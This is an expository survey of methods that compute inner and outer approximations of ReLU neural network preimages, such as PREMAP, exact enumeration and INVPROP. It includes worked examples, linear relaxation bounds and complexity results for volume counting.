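# Inner approximations of neural network preimages with volume-guided refinement

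## Preimages, inner approximations and coverage

A neural network is a function from one list of numbers to another. The input might be a car's position and speed, and the output a score for each action its controller could take. The preimage of a set of outputs is the set of inputs for which the network's output is in that set. For example, the preimage of the outputs in which "steer left" scores highest is the set of situations in which the car steers left. Control engineers call the preimage a backward reachable set. According to *BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026), they use it to find the starting states from which a system can fail and those from which it certainly reaches a target, and to explain a network's decisions.

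Exact preimages take too much computation for all but small networks, so researchers approximate them. An inner approximation is a set that lies inside the preimage, so every input in it produces a desired output. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds one from many flat-sided pieces and uses estimated volumes to decide where more pieces would help. The obvious measure of such a method is how much of the preimage the pieces cover. Before relying on a coverage figure, readers need to know whether the method proves it, estimates it from random samples or bases it on an assumption.

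### Two questions about the same inputs

Most research on verifying neural networks addresses the yes-or-no question of whether every input in a given set produces an output with a given property. In the usual formulation, given in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), a verifier either proves the property for all the inputs or returns a counterexample, which is an input that violates it. The most studied case is local robustness, where the inputs are all the small alterations of one correctly classified image and the property is that the class stays the same. In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) write the question as whether F(x) > 0 for all x in a box.

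The field's annual competition scores tools on this. Under the rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), a tool earns ten points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing for running out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN won in 2026, and the preimage methods reuse much of its machinery.

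Although a "yes" settles the matter, a "no" doesn't show how much of the box the network fails on. A network that fails in one tiny corner gets the same verdict as one that fails on half the box. In *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025) argue for computing preimages because a counterexample may be isolated, whereas the preimage of the bad outputs shows where the whole region of failure is and how large it is. Developers can then collect training data from that region or have a deployed system avoid it.

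So the preimage question has two parts: which inputs in the box behave, and what share of the box are they? Zhang and colleagues turn the second part into a formal property with three ingredients, an input set I, an output set O and a proportion p between 0 and 1. The property holds when

volume of {x in I : f(x) in O} ÷ volume of I ≥ p,

where f is the network. Setting p to 1 gives back the yes-or-no question. Their running example is a small network with two hidden layers of ten neurons that assigns each point of a square to one of four parking lots, one lot per quadrant. With p = 0.9, the property requires the network to choose the first lot on at least 90% of the first lot's area.

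"Share" here means share by volume, with every point in the box counting equally. If some inputs occur far more often than others in use, 90% of the volume may contain much more or much less than 90% of the cases. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) adds support for unequal weights, but volume remains the usual measure.

### The objects involved

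In each layer of a ReLU network except the last, every neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant to get h, and outputs ReLU(h) = max(h, 0), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer computes weighted sums without applying ReLU. ReLU is linear on each side of zero, so the whole network is linear on any region where no neuron's h changes sign. Preimages are hard to compute because there can be very many such regions.

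The input box C sets a lower and an upper limit for each input coordinate. The output set O contains the outputs y that satisfy a finite list of linear inequalities, each of the form c·y + d ≥ 0. For example, requiring the first of four classes to score highest takes three inequalities: y₁ − y₂ ≥ 0, y₁ − y₃ ≥ 0 and y₁ − y₄ ≥ 0. The preimage is {x in C : f(x) in O}. Adding a final linear layer that computes g(x) = c·f(x) + d for each inequality builds these conditions into the network. An input then belongs to the preimage exactly when it lies in the box and every g(x) is at least 0. Without the box, the preimage could extend to infinity, and shares of volume would make no sense. Within the box, the preimage always has a well-defined volume because the network is a continuous function, as *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023) notes.

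A polytope is a bounded region defined by finitely many linear inequalities. Boxes, triangles and hexagons are all polytopes. Every polytope is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Preimages are often not convex, and according to Albool and Shoukry they frequently consist of many separate parts. This is why the approximations use unions of polytopes. Zhang and colleagues also keep the polytopes disjoint, so that the volume of the union is the sum of their volumes.

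An inner approximation, or under-approximation, is a set contained in the preimage. An outer approximation, or over-approximation, is a set that contains the whole preimage. Any input in the inner set has a wanted output, and any input in the box but outside the outer set has an unwanted one. Inputs in the outer set but not the inner set may have either kind of output.

A method is sound if it never asserts something false, so a sound inner approximation never includes an input with the wrong output. For nearly every tool in the field, this guarantee holds only up to rounding, because the tools calculate with floating-point numbers. LeCates and Wu (2026) point this out about their own program and the other leading ones in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*. When researchers in this area call a containment proved, they mean proved for exact arithmetic. Rounding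 also affects the checking of counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues tightened the competition's rules in 2026 but concede that an input extremely close to the boundary can still change sides with the numerical details of how a computer runs the network.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. The box is a square of area 4. Let the network have two hidden neurons and one output:

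h₁ = x₁ + x₂

h₂ = x₁ − x₂

g = 1 − ReLU(h₁) − ReLU(h₂)

The wanted outputs are those with g ≥ 0. The diagonals of the square are the lines h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 0, and they cut it into four triangles of area 1. The signs of h₁ and h₂ are fixed inside each triangle, so g is linear there and the part where g ≥ 0 is easy to find.

| Triangle | Signs | g | Condition for g ≥ 0 | Wanted area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
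| Left | h₁ < 0, h₂ < 0 | 1 | always true | 1 |
| Top | h₁ ≥ 0, h₂ < 0 | 1 − x₁ − x₂ | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | 0.75 |
| Bottom | h₁ < 0, h₂ ≥ 0 | 1 − x₁ + x₂ | x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1 | 0.75 |
| Right | h₁ ≥ 0, h₂ ≥ 0 | 1 − 2x₁ | x₁ ≤ 1/2 | 0.25 |

From the top triangle, the condition removes a smaller triangle with corners (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1/2, 1/2). This smaller triangle has base 1 and height 1/2, so its area is 0.25. By symmetry, the condition removes the same area from the bottom triangle. In the right triangle, it leaves only the tip between the centre of the square and the line x₁ = 1/2, which has area 0.25. The preimage therefore has area 1 + 0.75 + 0.75 + 0.25 = 2.75 out of 4, or 68.75% of the box.

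The four parts form a hexagon with corners (−1, −1), (0, −1), (1/2, −1/2), (1/2, 1/2), (0, 1) and (−1, 1). The preimage is a single polytope because both ReLU terms enter g with a minus sign. A network with mixed signs could easily have a nonconvex or disconnected preimage. An ordinary verifier checking whether g ≥ 0 on the whole square would return "no", possibly with the counterexample (1, 0), where g = −1. It would not report that g ≥ 0 on 68.75% of the square.

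### Coverage, and what each kind of set can prove

Coverage is the volume of the approximation divided by the volume of the true preimage. It is at most 1 for an inner approximation and at least 1 for an outer one, and values closer to 1 are better in both cases.

In the example, the left half of the square (x₁ ≤ 0) lies within the hexagon, so it is an inner approximation. Its area is 2, which gives a coverage of 2 ÷ 2.75, or about 0.73. The part of the square with x₁ ≤ 1/2 contains the hexagon, so it is an outer approximation. Its area is 3, and its coverage is about 1.09.

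Coverage is easy to confuse with the share of the box that the inner set fills. The left half of the square has a coverage of 73% but fills 50% of the box. The second figure matters for safety because it means that at least half of all inputs in the square have a wanted output. Calculating it takes only the areas of the inner set and the box, whereas calculating coverage requires the volume of the true preimage, which nobody knows for a network of realistic size.

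Suppose someone wants to show that at least 90% of the inputs in a box are safe. An inner approximation that fills 90% of the box proves this, because every point in it is safe and any safe points it misses can only raise the share. An outer approximation that fills 90% of the box, or even 99%, does not prove it, because most of its points may be unsafe. In the example, the outer set of area 3 proves only that at most 75% of the inputs are safe. It would still be a valid outer approximation if the true preimage had area 0.01 or were empty. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues rule out outer approximations for proving "at least p" properties, and Björklund and colleagues likewise regard the guarantee from an inner set as stronger.

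An inner set can also be too small to prove a true claim. The claim "at least 60% of the square is safe" is true, since 68.75% is safe, but the left half covers only 50% of the square and so can't prove it. A large enough inner approximation would prove it. The claim "at least 80% is safe" is false, so no inner approximation can prove it. The outer set refutes this claim because it covers only 75% of the square. Together, the two sets show that the safe share is between 50% and 75%. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, apply this kind of reasoning to random inputs. They find regions that are certainly safe and regions that are certainly unsafe, and use them to compute a guaranteed range for the probability of a safe output.

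An outer approximation can also be used to get an inner one. If it encloses all the inputs with *unwanted* outputs, the rest of the box is an inner approximation of the inputs with wanted outputs. However, a box with polytopes removed from it is generally harder to work with than a list of polytopes.

Some uses call for covering the preimage rather than staying inside it. Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, train a network to mark the states from which a vehicle can remain safe indefinitely. The researchers approximate the set of states where the trained network makes mistakes, which is a preimage, with boxes. They then draw states from the boxes, check each one exactly and use them to correct the network. Because of this check, a box that includes states outside the preimage only wastes samples, but mistakes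 in a region the boxes miss go uncorrected. A separate verifier then gives the final proof of safety. An inner approximation is necessary when there is no such later check, for instance when an engineer treats the computed set as a list of safe starting states, because a single wrong point is then a hazard.

### Estimating volume by sampling

Calculating the exact volume of a polytope is expensive when there are many dimensions, and the volume of the preimage itself is usually unknown. Researchers therefore fall back on a Monte Carlo estimate. Draw N points at random, uniformly from the box, count how many land in the set, and compute

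estimated volume = volume of the box × (points in the set ÷ N).

Testing whether a point lies in a polytope means checking a few inequalities, and testing whether it lies in the preimage means running the network once and checking the output. If one drew 10,000 points from the example square, about 6,875 would land in the hexagon, giving an area estimate of 4 × 0.6875 = 2.75. The estimate varies from one sample of points to the next, with a typical error of about 0.02.

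Zhang and colleagues estimate the preimage's volume in this way to calculate their coverage ratios. They also estimate the polytopes' volume when deciding whether to stop. Marzari and colleagues define the general task as finding disjoint polytopes inside the preimage with coverage of at least some chosen c, and note that in practice researchers measure c against an estimated volume. Published results therefore typically include a proof that the polytopes lie inside the preimage, which holds regardless of the sampling, but only an estimate of the coverage. The reliability of that estimate depends on how many points the researchers drew and how they used them.

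### Linear bounds from a single ReLU to a whole network

The proof of containment uses linear relaxation, which replaces each ReLU with two straight lines, one below it and one above. Suppose that over the box a neuron's input h stays between l and u. If u ≤ 0, the neuron always outputs 0, and if l ≥ 0, it always outputs h. Both outputs are already linear and need no relaxation. If l < 0 < u, the input can have either sign, and the neuron is called unstable.

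For the upper line, look at the two ends of the interval. ReLU equals 0 at h = l and u at h = u. The chord through these two points has slope u/(u − l) and vanishes at h = l, so its equation is u(h − l)/(u − l). ReLU is convex, which means that its graph never rises above a chord, and so

ReLU(h) ≤ u(h − l)/(u − l) for every h between l and u.

No other line does better. Any line that stays above ReLU at both ends of the interval stays above the chord everywhere between them.

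For the lower line, take αh with any α from 0 to 1. This line never exceeds ReLU(h), because αh ≤ h when h is positive and αh ≤ 0 when h is negative. No single α is always best, as *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (2021) explains. With α = 0 the line is exact for negative inputs and poor for positive ones, and with α = 1 the reverse holds. The area between the chord and the lower line is (u − l)(u − α(u + l))/2, which is smallest at α = 1 if u is greater than −l, and at α = 0 if u is less than −l. CROWN, an early and influential method of this kind, picks the slope by this rule. Later researchers tuned α instead. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) describes how gradient ascent, which improves the slopes step by step, can find the ones that give the tightest bound on the final output. Since every α from 0 to 1 is valid, a poor search makes the bound looser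 but still sound.

In the example, h₁ and h₂ both range from −2 to 2, and for each of them

αh ≤ ReLU(h) ≤ h/2 + 1.

The chord's error is largest at h = 0, where the chord gives 1 and the true value is 0. In general the error there is −ul/(u − l), which shrinks as the interval narrows.

To bound the whole network, the method works backwards from the output g, written as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's ReLUs. For a lower bound on g, it replaces each ReLU that has a positive weight with its lower line and each one that has a negative weight with its chord, so no replacement can increase the total. The result is linear in the neurons' inputs h. Each input is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, so the method substitutes in that sum exactly and then replaces the previous layer's ReLUs in the same way. At the end only the input coordinates remain, in an expression a·x + b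 that is no greater than g(x) anywhere in the box. Swapping the roles of the two lines gives an upper bound. Li and colleagues, in their alpha-beta-CROWN tutorial, compare the procedure to backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients in training, and say it takes about as long to run. The method also needs l and u for every neuron, which it can get by running the same procedure with that neuron in place of the output.

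An alternative that needs less computation is to push ranges forward through the network, one neuron at a time. In the example, each ReLU output lies between 0 and 2, so this method gives g ≥ 1 − 2 − 2 = −3, while the true minimum is −1. The bound is loose because the method ignores that h₁ and h₂ share the same inputs and cannot both equal 2 at once. Backward substitution accounts for the shared inputs and gives g ≥ −2, which is better but still loose.

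Wherever the linear lower bound a·x + b is at least 0, g is also at least 0, so the points of the box where a·x + b ≥ 0 form a polytope inside the preimage. How much of the preimage this polytope fills depends on how many neurons are unstable and how wide their intervals are. On a region with no unstable neurons, the bounds equal g, so the polytope is exactly the part of the preimage in that region. The four triangles in the example are regions of this kind, so their areas add up to the preimage's true area of 2.75.

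## Exact preimages and why they do not scale (2019–2023)

The calculation that divided the example square into four triangles works for any ReLU network. It starts with an activation pattern, which is a choice of sign for every neuron's input h. A neuron is on if its h is positive and off if it is negative. Under a fixed pattern the network is linear, so the output condition and the sign choices both become linear inequalities on the inputs. Together with the limits of the box, these inequalities define a polytope, which is empty if no input in the box produces that pattern. The preimage is the union of these polytopes over all 2ⁿ patterns, where n is the number of neurons.

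*Exact Preimages of Neural Network Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Matoba and Fleuret, 2020) does this calculation one layer at a time, working backwards. A linear layer maps x to Wx + a, so the preimage of the polytope Az ≤ b is the single polytope AWx ≤ b − Aa. Stepping back through a layer of n ReLUs can turn one polytope into as many as 2ⁿ, one for each pattern of active and inactive ReLUs. Each of these is then carried back through the earlier layers separately, so the number of polytopes multiplies from layer to layer in a deep network.

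In the example, g ≥ 0 means z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1, where z₁ and z₂ are the two ReLU outputs. Stepping back through the ReLUs gives a condition on h₁ and h₂ for each of the four patterns. Substituting h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂ then gives inequalities on the inputs.

| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Output condition | Inequalities on the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 ≤ 1 (always true) | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 |
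| on | off | h₁ ≤ 1 | 0 ≤ x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 |
| off | on | h₂ ≤ 1 | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, 0 ≤ x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1 |
| on | on | h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1 | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, x₁ ≤ 1/2 |

Within the square, these are the same four pieces as before, and their union has a coverage of exactly 1, with no sampling. However, the method splits the hexagon, which is a single polytope, into four polytopes because it cuts wherever a neuron switches between on and off.

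### Aircraft advisories and interpolants

Matoba and Fleuret wanted to know whether an aircraft that follows a network's advice could still come dangerously close to another one. The network receives the other aircraft's position and angle of approach and picks one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. An earlier method, by Julian and Kochenderfer, divided the space of situations into cells. When a cell straddles the boundary between two advisories, that method has to allow for both, and the extra possibilities accumulate over the encounter. Using smaller cells reduces the problem slowly, since at least 5.1% of cells straddle a boundary with 40 divisions per axis, and at least 1.0% still do with 200 divisions, or eight million cells. Exact preimages of the five advisories avoid the problem because they follow the boundaries exactly, and they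 need to be computed only once.

Matoba and Fleuret shrank the network to make this feasible. Julian and Kochenderfer had used five layers of 25 neurons, which have 2¹²⁵ patterns. Matoba and Fleuret reached similar accuracy, above 97%, with a single layer of 24 by training directly on the choice of advisory and using the problem's left-right symmetry. Their published map shows the exact preimages of all five advisories for a smaller network, with 16 neurons and about 96% accuracy, and fixes the angle of approach so that only two inputs remain. They gave no running times, but conjectured that finding a preimage takes about as much computation as one exact verification query, which in the worst case is also exponential in the number of neurons.

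A year earlier, Dathathri, Gao and Murray, in *Inverse Abstraction of Neural Networks Using Symbolic Interpolation*, had given up exactness to get fewer pieces. Their program also works backwards, one layer at a time. At each layer it looks for an interpolant, which here is a simple union of polytopes that contains every value leading to a wanted output and excludes the values that a sample of inputs with unwanted outputs produces there. It generates candidate separating planes, checks them against that one layer with a verifier, and uses any counterexample to correct them. The result is a sound outer approximation of the preimage. Running the same procedure on the unwanted outputs and taking the complement gives a sound inner one.

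One test network, with two hidden layers of ten neurons, classified points in a square by quadrant. For one quadrant, the outer approximation had five polytopes and the inner one had two. For a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart, each approximation took under five minutes, and each inner one was a single polytope. When the researchers replaced the controller with a rule taken from one of the outer approximations, the rule still achieved a perfect score.

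Dathathri and colleagues did not measure coverage. Their theorem guarantees that the outer set excludes the sampled points, 150 of them in the quadrant example, but does not limit how much unwanted volume the set includes between those points. The best evidence that the inner and outer sets are close comes from a network with four layers of 16 neurons, where the two sets together were enough to determine, for 49 of 50 test points, whether all nearby inputs get the same class. Running time grew almost linearly with the number of layers, since each check involves one layer, but exponentially with the number of neurons per layer. Dathathri and colleagues plotted times on a scale reaching 3,000 seconds for networks of at most four layers of 20 neurons.

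### What the exact method costs

Zhang and colleagues later timed Matoba and Fleuret's method against PREMAP on two tasks. For the parking task, they trained a network with a single hidden layer of 20 neurons, which they say is small enough for the exact method to finish. The vertical collision avoidance task used nine networks, each with one hidden layer of 21 neurons. The four inputs to these networks are the relative altitude, the climb rates of the two aircraft and a time. Zhang and colleagues fixed the other aircraft's climb rate, leaving three inputs free.

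| Task | Neurons | Free inputs | Patterns | Polytopes (average) | Time (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 20 | 2 | 1,048,576 | 13 | 3,175 s |
| Collision avoidance | 21 | 3 | 2,097,152 | 131 | 6,363 s |

PREMAP's inner approximations, with about 90% coverage or more, took roughly 1 and 11 seconds.

Dividing patterns by time gives about 330 patterns per second in both rows. The extra neuron doubled both the number of patterns and the running time. For the four parking lots, the number of polytopes ranged from 7 to 20, but the time stayed between 3,111 and 3,207 seconds. The program therefore almost certainly tested every pattern in turn and found nearly all of them empty. At that rate, a network with 40 neurons would take about 105 years.

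A better program could skip most of this work. In a one-layer network with two inputs, each neuron switches along a straight line. The k-th line crosses the earlier ones in at most k − 1 points, so it passes through at most k regions and adds at most k new ones. Twenty lines therefore make at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 211 regions, compared with more than a million patterns. With three inputs, 21 planes make at most 1,562 regions. A program that moved from each region to its neighbours would avoid more than 99.9% of the patterns in both tasks, so the published times are longer than exact enumeration needs to take on these two networks.

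Deeper networks also have far fewer regions than patterns when there are few inputs. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, proved that the average number of patterns that occur in a freshly initialised network is bounded by the number of neurons raised to the power of the number of inputs, whatever the depth. Their experiments found much the same during training. The bound is useful for two or three inputs, but for a digit classifier with 784 pixels as inputs and 600 neurons it is 600⁷⁸⁴, far more than the 2⁶⁰⁰ possible patterns. There is also no quick way to find out beforehand how many regions a given network has. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, showed that counting them is already #P-hard with one hidden layer, and hard even to approximate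 with two or more.

### Why counting is #P-hard

The class NP consists of yes-or-no problems in which a short certificate lets a computer confirm a "yes" in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Sälzer and Lange (2022) proved in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* that deciding whether a preimage contains any point is in NP. The certificate is an activation pattern, which reduces the problem to a set of linear inequalities that a computer can solve in polynomial time. The class #P contains the corresponding counting problems, which ask for the number of solutions. A problem is #P-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in #P. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

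In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) proved that counting the inputs that violate a property is #P-complete, meaning it is both #P-hard and in #P. Their proof turns 3-SAT formulas into networks. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each joining three true-or-false variables or their negations with "or". The 3-SAT problem asks whether any assignment makes every clause true, and counting the assignments that do is a standard #P-complete problem.

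The translation writes true as 1 and false as 0. The negation of x becomes 1 − x. A clause with entries q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),

which equals 1 if at least one entry is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The network's output is the sum over all clauses, so it equals the number of clauses exactly when the assignment satisfies the whole formula. Sälzer and Lange give an example with four variables:

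(X₀ or X₁ or X₂) and (not X₀ or X₁ or not X₂) and (not X₁ or X₂ or X₃).

Each clause is false for two of the 16 assignments, and no assignment makes two clauses false, so ten assignments satisfy the formula. The network outputs 3 on exactly those ten inputs. Anyone who could quickly count the inputs with output 3 could therefore quickly count the satisfying assignments. In a second paper, *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) point out that enumerating the inputs is at least as hard as counting them, since a complete list also gives the count.

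The proof assumes that every input is 0 or 1. It does not carry over directly to real-valued inputs, because setting all four to 1/2 also gives an output of 3, and the same setting produces the required output even for formulas that no assignment satisfies. Sälzer and Lange found that a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues tried to exclude such inputs with a component that accepts every value between 0 and 1. Their repair uses |x − 1/2| − 1/2, which a network can compute with two ReLUs and which is zero only when x is 0 or 1.

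After this repair, the wanted inputs are isolated points with no volume, but coverage measures volume. Additional ReLUs can give them volume by passing each input through a ramp that outputs 0 up to x = 1/4 and 1 from x = 3/4 onwards, and subtracting from the network's output a bump that is positive only between those values. With n variables, the preimage of "output at least the number of clauses" is then a set of separate cubes with sides of 1/4, one for each satisfying assignment. Its volume is the number of these assignments divided by 4ⁿ, which is 10/256 in the example. Computing the exact volume of a preimage is therefore #P-hard too.

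### What the result rules out, and what it leaves

Approximation is also hard in the worst case. As Marzari and colleagues note, no deterministic polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a count within any constant factor of the true count unless P = NP, that is, unless every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Suppose a sound polynomial-time method always covered at least 1% of the preimage. In the cube example, it would return a non-empty set exactly when the formula had a satisfying assignment, so it would solve 3-SAT. The same argument works for any guaranteed coverage above zero.

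These results concern the worst case over all networks, and particular families can be easy. Sälzer and Lange show that checking whether a preimage is empty takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit. But small networks can still be slow in practice. Marzari and colleagues built an exact counter that repeatedly halves the input box until a verifier finds each part entirely safe or entirely unsafe, or the part reaches a fixed decimal precision. On networks with 64 hidden neurons and two inputs, it took between three and four hours, and with five inputs it had not finished after 24 hours.

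The same paper introduces CountingProVe, a randomised method for estimating the violation rate. It repeatedly splits the box so that sampled violations fall evenly on both sides, keeping one side at random each time. It then counts exactly in the small piece that is left and scales the result up. For a network with a true violation rate of 55.22%, it returned a range of 54.13% to 57.5% in 34 minutes, with at least 99% confidence. On collision avoidance networks with 300 neurons, where the exact counter ran out of time, it took around four hours and returned ranges about three percentage points wide.

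Plain uniform sampling does better when violations are this common. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, 1.5 million random points estimate the share to within about 0.13 percentage points at 99% confidence, however many input dimensions the network has. Sampling works poorly for tiny preimages. If the preimage fills a billionth of the box, a sample of that size will probably miss it entirely, and an error that is small compared with the box can be far larger than the preimage.

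A percentage also doesn't identify which inputs are safe. That requires regions, either with a small permitted error, as in the Verona group's later probabilistic methods, or with a proof that every point is safe. The hardness result doesn't rule out sound inner approximations, because they may omit any share of the safe inputs. A program can stop at any time and return the polytopes it has proved safe so far, but unless P = NP, no such program can both run in polynomial time and guarantee a minimum coverage on every network.

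## INVPROP: outer bounds that use the output constraint (2023)

Kotha, Brix and colleagues designed INVPROP in *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (2023) to compute outer approximations, which enclose every input that leads to a given set of outputs. In November 2026, Albool and Shoukry still described it as giving only outer bounds. If INVPROP encloses the inputs with unwanted outputs instead, the rest of the box is an inner approximation, and a tighter enclosure makes that approximation larger.

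### From half-spaces to a formula

A half-space is the set of points on one side of a flat boundary. To find one that contains the preimage, choose a direction c, which is a list of weights for the input coordinates, and solve

minimise c·x over all x in the box with f(x) in O.

If the minimum is m, every point of the preimage satisfies c·x ≥ m. Repeating this for other directions gives more half-spaces, and together they enclose the preimage in a polytope. Using every direction would give the convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains the preimage. A finite list of directions gives a slightly larger set. A lower bound on m is enough, because any number below m also gives a valid but looser half-space.

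One can solve the problem exactly as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each unstable ReLU gets a variable that is 0 when the neuron is off and 1 when it is on. In the worst case the solver has to work through exponentially many on-off patterns, which is also what makes exact enumeration infeasible.

Kotha and colleagues therefore relax the problem to an ordinary linear program. Writing z for a ReLU's output, they require only that

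z ≥ 0, z ≥ h and z ≤ u(h − l)/(u − l).

These inequalities describe a triangle that contains the graph of ReLU between l and u. The real network's values always satisfy them, so the linear program's minimum is never above the true one. General solvers handle a single linear program quickly, but they are too slow for INVPROP, which needs bounds for every neuron many times.

The last step replaces the linear program with its Lagrangian dual, which turns constraints into penalties. Write the output conditions as Hf(x) + d ≤ 0 and choose a multiplier γ ≥ 0 for each of them. For any x that meets the conditions, γ·(Hf(x) + d) is at most 0, and so

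c·x ≥ c·x + γ·(Hf(x) + d).

Minimising the right-hand side over the whole box therefore gives a lower bound on m. The network output f(x) now appears in the quantity to minimise rather than in a constraint, so backward substitution can handle it. The result is a linear function of x, whose minimum over the box is at a corner given by the signs of its coefficients.

The bound is thus an explicit formula in α and γ. Gradient ascent starts with every α at 0.5 and every γ at 0.025 and adjusts them to raise the bound. Any α from 0 to 1 and any γ ≥ 0 give a valid bound, so the search can stop early. Setting γ = 0 removes the output condition, and the formula then gives the same bounds as earlier verifiers.

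In the example network, the wanted outputs satisfy ReLU(h₁) + ReLU(h₂) − 1 ≤ 0. To find how far right the preimage extends, minimise −x₁ under this condition. Both ReLUs have positive weights, so each gets the line αh. With the same α for both, and h₁ + h₂ = 2x₁, the lower bound is the minimum over the square of

−x₁ + γ(2αx₁ − 1).

At α = 1 and γ = 1/2, this expression equals −1/2 everywhere, which proves that x₁ ≤ 1/2 on the preimage and so gives the hexagon's right edge. At the starting value α = 0.5, no γ improves on x₁ ≤ 1, which the box already guarantees.

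### Why the bounds inside the network need repeated tightening

The triangles depend on l and u, the limits on each neuron's input. Ordinary verifiers compute these limits from the input box alone, so the limits also cover inputs that don't produce the outputs in question. INVPROP tightens them by bounding a neuron's input h, in place of c·x, under the output condition.

Kotha and colleagues show how much this can matter with a network that has one input x between −2 and 2 and computes

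y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(x + 1).

Suppose the target is 1 ≤ y ≤ 1.02. The first neuron's input is x itself. The input box limits x to between −2 and 2, and the output condition alone shows only that x is at most 1.02. Under both constraints together, x cannot be negative, because y would then be below 1. So y = 2x + 1, and x is at most 0.01. The true range of the neuron's input is 0 to 0.01, more than 100 times narrower than the overlap of the two separate ranges.

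In ordinary verification, a layer's limits depend only on the layers before it, so one pass from front to back is enough. An output condition makes them depend on the layers after it too, so narrowing the limits in one layer can narrow those in any other, including layers already processed. INVPROP therefore sweeps from the last hidden layer back to the input, updates the half-spaces, and repeats until they stop improving. In one control problem with a 21-layer network, repeated sweeps narrowed the ranges in the second hidden layer by two orders of magnitude and reduced the volume of the outer approximation by four orders of magnitude.

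The number of layer computations in a sweep grows with the square of the depth. Bounding any layer means carrying γ back from the output through the entire network to the input, so a network with L layers needs about L passes of length L, or roughly 441 layer computations for 21 layers. Verifiers usually avoid this. According to *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025), existing programs compute the limits inside the network once at the start and afterwards optimise only the bound on the final output. Each round then takes a single pass, so the computation per round grows in proportion to depth.

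### Enclosing the unwanted inputs in the example

Now suppose the target is the unwanted outputs, g ≤ 0, which means ReLU(h₁) + ReLU(h₂) ≥ 1. On the whole square, each ReLU is at most h/2 + 1, so the sum is at most x₁ + 2. The condition then gives x₁ ≥ −1, which already holds everywhere on the square. No neuron's range shrinks either, so further sweeps change nothing.

Input splitting gets the process moving. Cut the square at x₁ = 0 and take the left half, where h₁ and h₂ both range from −2 to 1. The chord is now (h + 2)/3, so g is at least −(1 + 2x₁)/3. For the direction x₁, the Lagrangian bound is the minimum over the half of

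x₁ − γ(1 + 2x₁)/3.

The bound is −1, the edge of the box, at γ = 0 and −2/3 at γ = 1. At γ = 3/2 the terms in x₁ cancel and the bound is −1/2, the best value available. A larger γ makes it worse, and at γ = 3 it is back to −1. Both ReLUs have negative weights in g, so the bound uses only their chords and does not depend on α.

Every unwanted input in the left half therefore has x₁ ≥ −1/2. With x₁ between −1/2 and 0, h₁ and h₂ can't fall below −3/2. Bounding them directly under the output condition gives the same limit. The narrower range lowers the chord, which gives a better bound on x₁.

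| Round | Range of x₁ | Range of h₁ and h₂ | Chord | Bound on unwanted inputs | Area certified as wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 to 0 | −2 to 1 | (h + 2)/3 | x₁ ≥ −1/2 | 1 |
| 2 | −1/2 to 0 | −3/2 to 1 | (2h + 3)/5 | x₁ ≥ −1/4 | 1.5 |
| 3 | −1/4 to 0 | −5/4 to 1 | (4h + 5)/9 | x₁ ≥ −1/8 | 1.75 |

A round that starts from x₁ ≥ −a ends with x₁ ≥ −a/2. The left half has area 2 and lies entirely inside the preimage, so ten rounds would certify 99.9% of it. The first round certifies only what the linear lower bound on g proves in a single pass, and later gains come from tightening.

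Tightening the bounds can't help in the right half without further splits. This half contains a wanted area of 0.75, but its four corners, (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 1) and (1, −1), all satisfy g ≤ 0. Any convex set that encloses the unwanted inputs must contain these corners, and therefore the whole half. INVPROP certifies nothing there until the region is split further, no matter how many half-spaces it computes.

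### Turning outer approximations into inner ones

The same construction works when the output must satisfy K conditions, g₁(x) ≥ 0 to g_K(x) ≥ 0. For each condition k, let B_k be an outer approximation of the inputs in the box with g_k(x) ≤ 0. Any input in the box that lies outside all of B₁ to B_K satisfies every condition, so removing these sets from the box leaves an inner approximation.

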